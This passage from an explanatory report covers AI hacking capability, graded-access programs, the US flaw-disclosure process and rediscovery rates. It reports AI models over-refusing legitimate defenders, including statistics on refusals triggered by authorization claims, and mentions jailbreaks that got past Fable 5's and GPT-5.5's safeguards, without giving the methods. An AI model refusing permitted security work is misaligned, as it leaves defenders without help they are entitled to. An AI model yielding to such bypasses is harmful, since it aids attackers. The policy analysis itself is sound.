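In his April essay, Lambert tried to show this mainly by arguing from cost. He guessed that running a model the size of Mythos would take about 100 high-end chips and cost around $10,000 a day, too much for most amateurs. He also admitted that hacking might be a "red line" beyond which publishing a model's weights becomes morally grey. The cost argument now looks weak, because a hosting company can spread the expense across many customers. According to Blanco, Anthropic used GLM-5.3 to build an exploit for a publicly known flaw for $20.40.

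On October 6, Lambert made a stronger argument from experience. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 was about as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview and that people had been able to download it for over a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He inferred that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine." He expected more attacks and some harm to society, but he rejected Wiblin's April prediction that a leak would be a disaster.

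Defenders were better prepared in September than in April, which weakens this inference. By September they had been using Mythos Preview for months, whereas in April almost none of the flaws it had found had been patched. The quiet September could mean that the danger was always small, or that withholding had worked. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai was also careful with its own release, delaying the weights by two weeks and giving selected security partners access first.

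A month is also too short to tell, because victims may not notice a break-in for much longer than that and may never learn which model the attacker used. Lambert himself said that the real answer would take years. According to Blanco, Lambert also points out that public reports link most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. But closed-model developers can watch for misuse on their own servers and report it, while nobody can watch how people use a downloaded model.

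Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* defends a similar view without relying on the quiet September. Criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but people would see it happening and could respond. The essay contrasts this with a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it. That difference makes open weights easier to accept, though people who had already lost money or medical care would not get it back. Society also could not recall the model, so it would have to repair its software faster, which many hospitals find hard.

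Lambert (2026) partly retreated from his earlier position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on October 30, after a wave of serious flaws and attacks. He now expected an expensive and turbulent change in how companies handle software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He wrote that he should have defined the word and given more credit to AI safety researchers who had discussed the risk reasonably. He also said he was nervous about his position and was not a cybersecurity expert.

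He kept the main claim, that releasing Mythos earlier would not have greatly upset the balance between attackers and defenders. One of his reasons is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit. He also thinks many criminals run their operations like businesses and don't change methods whenever a new flaw appears. He remained unsure whether anyone with such a model wanted to cause mass harm.

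Lambert also argues that open models are "providing balance," because most companies have more resources than most attackers and will probably adopt the models faster. Two weeks later he wrote that a major hack with a popular Chinese open-weight model was "a matter of when, not if," but he still opposed restricting open models over that risk. His argument about resources is plausible for the large technology companies he has in mind, but much weaker for a small hospital, which may have no one who can use the model and may still take weeks to install a patch. The hacker in Addis Ababa also had few resources, but the models supplied most of the skill he lacked.

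## The case for graded access

A security engineer at a bank, a technician at a small hospital and a hacker in Addis Ababa might all ask a model to build the same exploit. Publishing the model's weights would serve all three, while withholding the model would serve at most the bank. Supporters of graded access want the developer to distinguish between such users, giving everyone the harmless abilities and limiting the dangerous ones to people who can show who they are and what they do. The developer would then admit more people as defenders repair software and safeguards improve.

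### Differential access

The fullest version of this proposal appeared almost a year before Mythos Preview, in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The paper calls it *differential access*, which means shaping who can use AI with advanced hacking abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. IAPS complains that developers usually ask how criminals could misuse an ability, but not whether important defenders could use it safely. If developers deny the ability to everyone, foreign states may build or steal it anyway and find defenders unprepared.

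IAPS describes three approaches to access. Under *Promote Access*, a developer offers an ability widely, possibly as open weights, and encourages defenders to adopt it through early access or funding. This suits modest abilities but leaves little oversight of their use. Under *Manage Access*, the developer checks users and gives them different levels of access. This takes more administration and may favor organizations with the staff to handle it. Under *Deny by Default*, only a few closely monitored defenders get the ability. IAPS reserves this approach for extreme cases, such as a model that gives a small criminal group the powers of a state.

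The choice depends on the model, the defenders and the developer's goal. IAPS grades models on a scale borrowed from the AI Security Institute, from 0 for no cybersecurity skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state. A model's grade is its highest score in any area, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another is graded 5. Safeguards can lower the level that users reach. IAPS grades defenders by *maturity* (how secure they are and how well they can use new tools) and by *criticality* (how much other people depend on them). A specific goal, such as reducing flaws in open-source software, then narrows the list of defenders.

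Suppose a developer has a model called Lantern that builds exploits like an expert, at level 4, but detects intruders like an apprentice, at level 2. The developer treats Lantern as a 4, chooses Manage Access, and sets itself the goal of making hospital software safer. Three users apply:

- The company that makes the operating system on the hospital's computers is both mature and critical. It gets nearly the full model. Because spies would like to steal its access, it must also have excellent security.
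- An independent researcher who studies medical devices is skilled, but few people depend on her directly. She can use Lantern to build an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not to plan an attack on a particular hospital.
- The hospital is critical but has two overworked technicians and weak passwords. Direct access would help it little, and a thief with a technician's password would have Lantern too. A security firm therefore uses the model on the hospital's behalf and gives it the results.

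If Lantern performed at an apprentice's level in everything, the developer could promote it to all three. At level 6, the researcher would probably lose access, and the developer might run the tests itself and share only the findings.

IAPS admits that a model's ability is a stand-in for its risk, which is much harder to measure. It also accepts that developers may prefer to promote access to a model when open models are already as good. By that reasoning, the case for restricting access to Mythos Preview's exploit-building became much weaker when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

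### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, on February 5, 2026, two months before the Mythos announcement. The company released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling it the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the company's own risk scale.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code," which could come from a programmer or a criminal. Because the wording doesn't show which, OpenAI's program checks who is asking. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team, and a small invited group could try more permissive models. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, users who lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex because of the company's safeguards could regain it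 by joining the program. OpenAI hoped very few people would need to.

A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users at the highest access levels received GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less security work and can analyze compiled software without its source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed for a smaller set of defenders. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* reports that the program blocked even verified users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems without permission.

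On August 10, OpenAI set up two levels of access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue, which it recommends to most defenders, provides the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to do security work and refuse fewer requests for it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often three versions completed requests for advanced work, such as getting around a login or chaining exploits together. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent, the Blue version 2.0 percent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0 percent.

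Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test because GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses such requests. The test provides little evidence about the code review, malware analysis and incident response that Blue is meant for. It does show that a defender who needs a working exploit has to qualify for Red. Red mostly gives that defender a model that refuses less, not always a more capable one. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym, but GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better on the harder ExploitBench under its standard rules, and on a test that included writing vulnerability reports.

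OpenAI uses these access levels but also withholds models. Days before the August expansion, it delayed its next model, Astra, because the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios.

### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched on June 9, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's Dianne Penn explains in South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) that if a student asks Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in software, the response comes from the weaker Opus 4.8. A member of Project Glasswing can make the same request to Mythos 5 and get the stronger model's response.

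Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the public version blocks so many requests. Its classifiers stop requests that are clearly harmful, those that could serve either attack or defense, and many that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a "safety margin." Someone who tricks the classifiers a little will usually get help only with requests in the margin, such as routine defensive work. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

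Amazon researchers soon got past Fable 5's safeguards, getting it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. After learning of this, the US government put export controls on both models on June 12. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. In its tests, Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

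If so, the margin worked, because the trick gave attackers nothing new. But officials had no agreed way to tell a minor bypass from a dangerous one. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to use and to find. The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupts more harmless coding and debugging.

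For security professionals, Anthropic has the Cyber Verification Program, which at first offered a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. Since October it has had three levels, which also include Mythos:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, checking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
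| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, building exploits | Organizations with evidence of their testing work | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | None |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher levels of access. An individual who wants Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without industry credentials can get Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Existing members of Project Glasswing move to the highest level. No level permits extortion or the mass destruction of data.

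Anthropic recommends the Defense Access level to most operators of critical infrastructure, but they have to meet security requirements that become stricter on December 15. A hospital with weak passwords would have to strengthen them before it could use the model to fix its other security problems.

A defender could also get help without using the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from people who can steer a model themselves. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they can't ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos 5 into their products in this way, much as the security firm in the Lantern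 example would use its model.

### Why the companies started from opposite ends

OpenAI writes in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It wants objective criteria and increasingly automatic checks, so that small defenders can qualify, not just large ones. Anthropic began with a short list of users and added more as its safeguards improved.

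OpenAI and Anthropic were also deciding about different models. In April, OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough for a broad release of its models at the time, while Anthropic was dealing with the more dangerous Mythos Preview. OpenAI's delay of Astra suggests that it too becomes more restrictive when a model is dangerous enough.

By June, Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies looked similar. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes both companies as converging on selective access, which lets them earn money from powerful models while limiting the danger. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to prefer graded access to both withholding and open weights, though that doesn't make it a bad policy.

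### How well the checks and safeguards work

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their identity checks in detail but don't say how many impostors the checks catch or how many verified users misuse a model. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Graham Helton compares Anthropic's program with the checks banks make on their customers. Like a bank, Anthropic ties activity to a real person and looks for anything unusual. These checks should deter people who fear being caught, but they can't stop a verified user from lying about a target.

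The checks can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher one morning and that the company approved the researcher's application within three hours. It suggests that early approvals favored people with published research, credited discoveries or an established firm. If that is right, a beginner or a hospital technician would find it harder to qualify than a well-known researcher.

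Asking users to explain themselves in the conversation is a poor substitute for verification. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) finds that models refused legitimate defenders more often when they claimed to be authorized. Removing such claims lowered the refusal rate from 21.8 to 13.7 percent on the same tasks. Among requests with security-sensitive keywords, models refused 50.0 percent of those that claimed authorization and 28.7 percent of those that did not. The models may have treated the claims as tricks, and sometimes they are, as with the hacker in Addis Ababa. But an honest defender is then more likely to be refused if she explains her work than if she says nothing. Verifying her explanation outside the conversation avoids that problem.

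In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging requests by their technical content and ignoring stated intentions. Their criteria include how much a request contributes to an attack, how much it helps defense and how often legitimate users need it. This would let through much of the ordinary work that broad bans stop. But it can't distinguish a bank's tester from a thief who needs the same exploit, so the most dangerous requests still call for an identity check.

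Safeguards on public models have had mixed results. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not confirm how well the final version worked. Fable 5 held up better, though in a different test. Anthropic says an outside partner tried single harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques and the model complied with none, but an attacker with time and skill would not stop at single requests.

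This protection also hinders legitimate researchers. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes one who could not resume several sessions of exploit work with Claude in April. Once the system had flagged something in a conversation, it could reject even a simple follow-up, so researchers had to start again. Anthropic's figure of less than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions understates the effect on these researchers, because it averages over all customers, most of whom presumably never do security work. Verification doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, made for highly verified defenders, completed only 57.3 percent of the advanced requests in the August test, and Anthropic warns approved users that they may still be blocked.

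The restrictions on users do seem to be easing. GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses far less than its predecessor. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5, Anthropic's later public model, passes requests to a weaker model less often than Fable 5 did and lets anyone scan source code for vulnerabilities.

### Access without the means to use it

Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped write the IAPS proposal, now think that developers have carried out only half of it. The 2025 proposal suggested that a small group of major software makers use AI to find and fix flaws, and Project Glasswing closely resembles this. But *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into better defense at the organizations that need it most. It compares restricted access to a Covid lockdown, which gains time but saves few lives unless someone uses that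 time to make and distribute a vaccine.

Hospitals, for example, lack staff who can supervise a new tool without disrupting patient care, and they can't easily hire them. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, add that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They also want AI tools that recommend other protections when patching isn't feasible. For an X-ray machine, that might mean disconnecting it from the internet until it can be patched on a quiet night.

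Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government-backed effort in three steps. Officials would first decide whom to help, starting with services such as power and water and with software that many industries share. Developers, security companies and national laboratories would then turn the models into tools for those organizations and test the tools on digital copies of real control systems. Finally, engineers would work inside the organizations to install the tools, since free credits don't provide the staff to do it. Governments could pay for the work directly or promise to buy tools that meet a set standard.

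Anthropic's August decision to put Mythos 5 into existing security products addresses part of this criticism, because a hospital may already use one of them. But the decision doesn't fund the hospital's staff. Ee and Kraprayoon's main example of public funding is UPGRADE, an American program that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch security flaws in hospitals.

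## What governments' secrecy about software flaws teaches

Long before AI developers did, intelligence agencies had to choose between keeping a dangerous ability and helping defenders. They look for zero-days so they can spy on foreign targets, but hospitals and banks at home often run the same software. An agency that reports a flaw protects those hospitals and banks but loses a way into its targets. Keeping the flaw secret for the government's own use is called *retention*.

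The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" are the competing interests of different agencies. *Mythos and National Power*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode with Ben Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, describes Project Glasswing as an attempt to build a private version of the VEP.

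### How the process works

During the Cold War, American spies risked little by keeping software flaws secret, because the Soviet Union used its own communications technology. Once the internet put everyone on similar software, keeping a flaw secret left Americans exposed too. Even so, until the government adopted the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2010, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) could decide alone which flaws to keep secret, according to Jason Healey (2016), a researcher at Columbia University. Agencies then largely ignored the new policy until 2014, when the White House took over the review board.

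Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps:

1. An agency that has a new zero-day sends a description to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends keeping or disclosing it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five days to say how each choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies disagree, the review board votes.
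4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out. If the board chooses retention, it reviews the decision every year. When the government learns that someone else is exploiting the flaw, the board has one business day to decide again.

The board can also compromise, for example by telling only selected organizations about the flaw or by limiting how agencies use it. All of its members are from the government, including agencies that exploit flaws, such as the NSA and the CIA, and agencies that mainly protect American systems, such as the Department of Energy.

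In 2014 Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, published nine questions for the board to consider. Four concern the danger of leaving the flaw open: how widely important systems use the software, how serious the risk is, how much harm an enemy could do, and whether anyone can fix the flaw. Two ask how likely someone else is to find the flaw and whether the government would notice if they used it. The other three ask how badly the government needs the intelligence, whether it could get that intelligence another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it.

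Some flaws never reach the board because agencies don't have to submit those they bought under a nondisclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under certain agreements. In 2016 the FBI paid to use a tool that unlocked an iPhone but didn't buy the details of how it worked, so it had little to submit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, also objects to an exception for "sensitive operations," because nearly every offensive use of a flaw is sensitive. EFF warns that such exceptions could undermine the whole review process.

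EFF had sued for the 2010 policy and received only a redacted copy. In November 2017 the White House published a new charter that listed the agencies, the deadlines and the considerations. The government had argued in court that releasing some of this information would harm national security. The charter favors disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. It also requires annual reports with an unclassified summary.

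### The claim that the government discloses nine flaws in ten

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, gave a figure of 90 percent when he presented the 2017 charter, according to Gizmodo.

EFF's *The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is Unaccountable, Secretive, and Nonbinding* objects that neither journalists nor the public can check such claims. The percentage also leaves out flaws that skip the review, and it counts all flaws equally. An agency could report 91 minor flaws, keep the nine most useful for breaking into computers, and still truthfully claim 91 percent. But the NSA's remaining 9 percent included flaws that makers had fixed before the agency could notify them, so it withheld less than 9 percent.

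Healey used the percentage to estimate how many flaws the government keeps each year. Leaked documents showed that the NSA budgeted $25.1 million in one year to buy flaws. At $100,000 each, that would buy about 250, and the NSA would keep roughly 25 of them if it disclosed 91 percent. Healey assumed that the NSA found as many flaws itself and that other agencies bought as many again, for a total of about 75 kept each year. Assuming higher prices for the best flaws lowered the estimate to about 15.

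Healey concluded that the government kept dozens of flaws a year before 2014 and fewer than ten a year afterward, and that it held dozens in total. Many experts had suggested hundreds or thousands. His estimate for the years before 2014 depends on the 91 percent figure, which EFF says nobody can check. He had better evidence for the later period, including a report that the government kept only about two of the roughly 100 flaws it reviewed in one year.

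The first official count appeared years later. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures for fiscal year 2023, including ten flaws that the government had decided to keep secret in earlier years. If Healey's estimates still held in 2023, those ten would have been a large part of the stockpile, so either the government gave up much of what it had or it had been keeping more than he thought. The number retained would show which is true, but the page does not include it. The page also omits the number patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that figure.

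### Whether the process has changed

Thompson (2021), in *Assessing the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, Three Years After the VEP Charter*, concluded that the government had failed to deliver the transparency it promised. Only the process's reporting requirement is law, and a president can change the rest by notifying the congressional intelligence committees, so the public might not learn of a change for some time. Healey told Zero Day in early 2025 that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep a flaw secret unless they had a reason to disclose it.

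There is no public sign that this has happened, or that a new charter has replaced the 2017 one. The visible change in 2026 is Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. According to Inside Privacy, it has begun to collect and rank flaws from many industries. It helps defenders handle reported flaws, which is a different problem from deciding which flaws spies may keep secret. The security company Rapid7 wants the government to update the VEP as well. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) goes further and argues that governments, software makers and infrastructure operators need to coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally.

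### Why an agency might keep a flaw

The main reason to keep a flaw secret is the intelligence it provides. Supporters of secrecy add that disclosure may do little to weaken rivals. Healey cites the security specialists Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who see no clear evidence that Russia and China use the same zero-days as American agencies. If they use different ones, disclosing an American zero-day deprives American agencies of a way into systems without hindering Russia or China. Joyce defended secrecy on the White House website in 2017 by noting that he knew of no nation that disclosed every flaw it found.

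The lack of evidence that rivals have found the same flaws is weak support for secrecy, however, because Russia and China keep their zero-days secret too. EFF says that when the NSA keeps a flaw secret, it bets the security of hundreds of millions of computer users on nobody else finding it. Healey quotes Chris Inglis, a former NSA deputy director, who said of the agency's staff, "we are not the smartest guys on the planet." Thieves can also take what an agency has found, as the Shadow Brokers did with the NSA's tools. Healey thinks the country is better off with fewer flaws, even if rivals have found few of the same ones.

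Both sides are making a claim about expected costs. An agency should keep a flaw for another year only if

$$V > p_R D_R + p_L D_L$$

Here $V$ is the value of using the flaw for that year, $p_R$ is the probability that an enemy or a criminal independently finds and uses it, and $D_R$ is the damage that would follow. Similarly, $p_L$ is the probability that the agency's knowledge leaks, and $D_L$ is the damage that would result. The damage should include only what disclosure would have prevented, since some victims would never have installed the patch.

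Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a firewall that protects both a foreign ministry and thousands of American hospitals. In this invented example, the intelligence is worth $30 million a year, and criminals who found the flaw would do $300 million of damage. A leak would cost $500 million, because it would give many people a finished exploit at once. It has a 1 percent chance of happening, so its expected cost is $5 million. Subtracting that from the value of the intelligence leaves $25 million, so the agency should keep the flaw secret only if the chance of rediscovery, $p_R$, is below 25/300, or about 8.3 percent.

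In practice, nobody can reliably measure the value of a foreign ministry's secrets or the harm from a closed emergency room. But the example shows why the rate of rediscovery matters, and two 2017 studies estimated it.

### How often two people find the same flaw

The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, obtained 14 years of data from a private group that develops exploits. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* treats this group as a stand-in for a state agency and calls it BUSBY to hide its identity. The researchers divided the data into equal periods. At the end of each period, they counted how many of the flaws BUSBY held had become public, removed those, and carried the others forward. They then took the median rate at which flaws became public across all periods. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years, though a quarter stayed secret for less than about a year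 and a half.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used the records of software makers instead. They looked for flaws that two different parties had reported in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android or the encryption library OpenSSL. In their first version, they wrongly counted some duplicates that Google's testing software had generated. They then checked the Chrome records by hand and published lower figures in October.

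| | Ablon | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 207 from one private group, 2002 to 2016 | 2,679 from four software projects, nearly all of high or critical severity, 2009 to 2017 |
| What counts as rediscovery | A flaw the group held became public | A second party reported the flaw to its maker |
| Rate within three months | 0.87 percent | 9.5 percent for Chrome, 20.2 percent for Android |
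| Main rate | 5.7 percent in a year | 12.7 percent overall, from 3.5 percent for OpenSSL to 21.9 percent for Android |

With Ablon's yearly rate, the expected cost of keeping the firewall flaw is $22.1 million, so the NSA should keep it. With the overall rate from Herr and colleagues, the expected cost rises to $43.1 million, so the NSA should report it.

Part of the gap comes from differences in the flaws. BUSBY chose flaws that it could turn into exploits, while software makers receive reports of every kind. More people find easy flaws, and rewards for reporting flaws probably draw many people to the same code. Bugcrowd, a company that runs such reward programs, told Herr and colleagues that its most severe flaws had the lowest duplicate rate, at 16.9 percent, compared with 28.1 percent for the next most severe level.

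The studies also compared different people. Ablon compared one private group with the public, while Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw. Their method misses some rediscoveries because people have little reason to report a flaw once it is public. For example, two teams independently found Heartbleed, a famous flaw from 2014, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

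Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, read the RAND figures as a sign that the government might be right to disclose very little. He also noted their main weakness: they do not measure how often a rival agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. The true risk could therefore be higher than 5.7 percent, or lower if foreign spies search different software. BUSBY's data remain private, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis, and BUSBY, as a group active in the exploit market, benefits if exploits seem long-lived.

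In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues combined the rediscovery rate with an estimate of the NSA's stockpile and suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might explain up to one-third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They removed that calculation from the revision because nobody outside the government knows how its flaws differ from others. The Shadow Brokers' release provides a little direct evidence of rediscovery, since someone else had already found and used one of five serious flaws. Herr and colleagues warn against treating this as a rate because the five may not represent the NSA's collection.

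### Whether AI makes rediscovery more common

Both studies describe a period when people did most of the searching with much weaker tools. If a program has 1,000 flaws that current methods can find, and a rival finds 50 of them at random, the rival has a 5 percent chance of finding any particular flaw. If AI lets the rival find 500, the chance rises to 50 percent.

But AI may also reveal flaws that nobody could find before. If the total rises to 5,000, a rival who finds 500 at random has only a 10 percent chance of finding any particular one. Real searches would not be random. Two teams that run the same model on the same code will probably overlap more, and teams with different models and expertise will overlap less.

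Evidence from 2026 suggests that the rediscovery rate is rising but does not show by how much. Anthropic cited more frequent rediscovery as a reason for shortening its disclosure deadlines. The White House wants Gold Eagle to "reduce duplicative scanning efforts," which implies that several organizations are already searching the same code. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* predicts that both attackers and defenders will automate the search for flaws on a large scale. At a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), which assigns public identifiers to known flaws, the organizers reported that AI was increasing the number of reports. But more reports do not necessarily mean a larger share of duplicates, and none of these organizations appears to have published a rate to compare with those from 2017.

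The overlap is far from complete. In the curl project, people found 18 flaws that an earlier Mythos scan had missed. Still, Mythos Preview found flaws that had survived for 17 and 27 years, so flaws now seem less likely to stay secret for long. An agency with an old zero-day should expect to use it for less time and to face a higher risk that others find it. In the firewall example, an increase in that risk of only about half over Ablon's figure would be enough that the NSA should report the flaw.

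### Keeping a finding or keeping the finder

A government agency that keeps a software flaw secret leaves every computer running that software vulnerable, including those in its own country. A developer that withholds a model can still report the flaws the model finds, and the resulting patches also protect people who never get access to it. Governments' experience is therefore a strong argument against keeping flaws secret, but a much weaker one against withholding a model that finds them.

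The incentives also differ. A spy can use a secret flaw only until it is repaired. Anthropic gains nothing obvious from leaving a flaw in FreeBSD open, and it gets good publicity when the flaw is repaired. It may gain from being the only company with such a model, but it can report every flaw without losing that advantage.

A developer can publish a model's results without releasing the model, as Anthropic did on November 30, 2026, with four papers of results from an internal Claude model. The papers concern lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods based on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting such methods because they are meant to resist quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack and three support the security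 of some lattice systems.

The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems with extra structure. It runs in *quasi-polynomial* time, so as the problem gets larger, the work grows faster than any fixed power of its size but much more slowly than exponentially. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve and advises organizations to keep moving to the new standards.

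Publication let cryptographers begin that assessment immediately. They did not need the model, because the papers came with proofs that a computer can check.

The attack also left the standards unbroken, so publishing it gave criminals little they could use. The decision to publish is harder when a method threatens encryption that people rely on today, because replacing that encryption can take years. In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch to new encryption because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). Officials can warn people this way without giving attackers the method, but outsiders then have to take the warning on trust.

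Most of Mythos Preview's findings are ordinary software flaws, which Anthropic cannot publish before someone fixes them. Until then, each one carries the same risks of rediscovery and theft as a retained flaw, even though nobody is using it to spy. If 1,000 such flaws waited three months for a patch, about nine would become public in that time at Ablon's rate. At the rate that Herr and colleagues found for Chrome, other people would find about 95. The Chrome figure is probably the better guide, because it comes from reported flaws that were waiting for a fix. Withholding a model therefore avoids the main fault of retention only to the extent that software makers patch the flaws it finds. American intelligence agencies do not collect figures on how many of the flaws they disclose are patched.

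Some users of a withheld model may also want flaws to stay unpatched. The CyberWire cites an Axios report that the NSA was using Mythos Preview by April, and notes that the model is valuable for both defense and attack. No public evidence shows that the NSA has used it to stockpile flaws. But if the agency found a flaw with the model and kept it secret, Anthropic's decision to restrict access would not make the hospital any safer.

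## How long before others have the same capability

Defenders given a withheld model have a head start only until attackers get an equally capable one, and many attackers would prefer an open-weight model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far, in months, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking.

### How AISI measures the lag

AISI tests an open-weight model, looks for the closed model that did about as well, and counts the months between their release dates. If an open model from June performs like a closed model from February, the lag is four months.

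In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results from two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 narrow tasks that each need a particular skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and the eight hardest require at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second kind used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to attack from end to end. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it.

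The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On the narrow tasks it did about as well as Opus 4.6, a lag of 4.3 months according to Clark in *Import AI 465*. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI therefore estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

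GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the network until about step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that open models generalize less well than their scores on short tests suggest. AISI trusts the longer time estimate less because AISI has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

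Neither figure showed how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview, since GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before April. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the remaining gap in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model earns points for each stage it reaches between triggering a flaw and taking full control. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of the points and Mythos Preview earned 57.2 percent.

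### How open models caught up

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 on average in a network-attack test called The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole test once in ten attempts, which no model had done before April. But on ExploitBench it never took full control with any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models did so with 20 on average.

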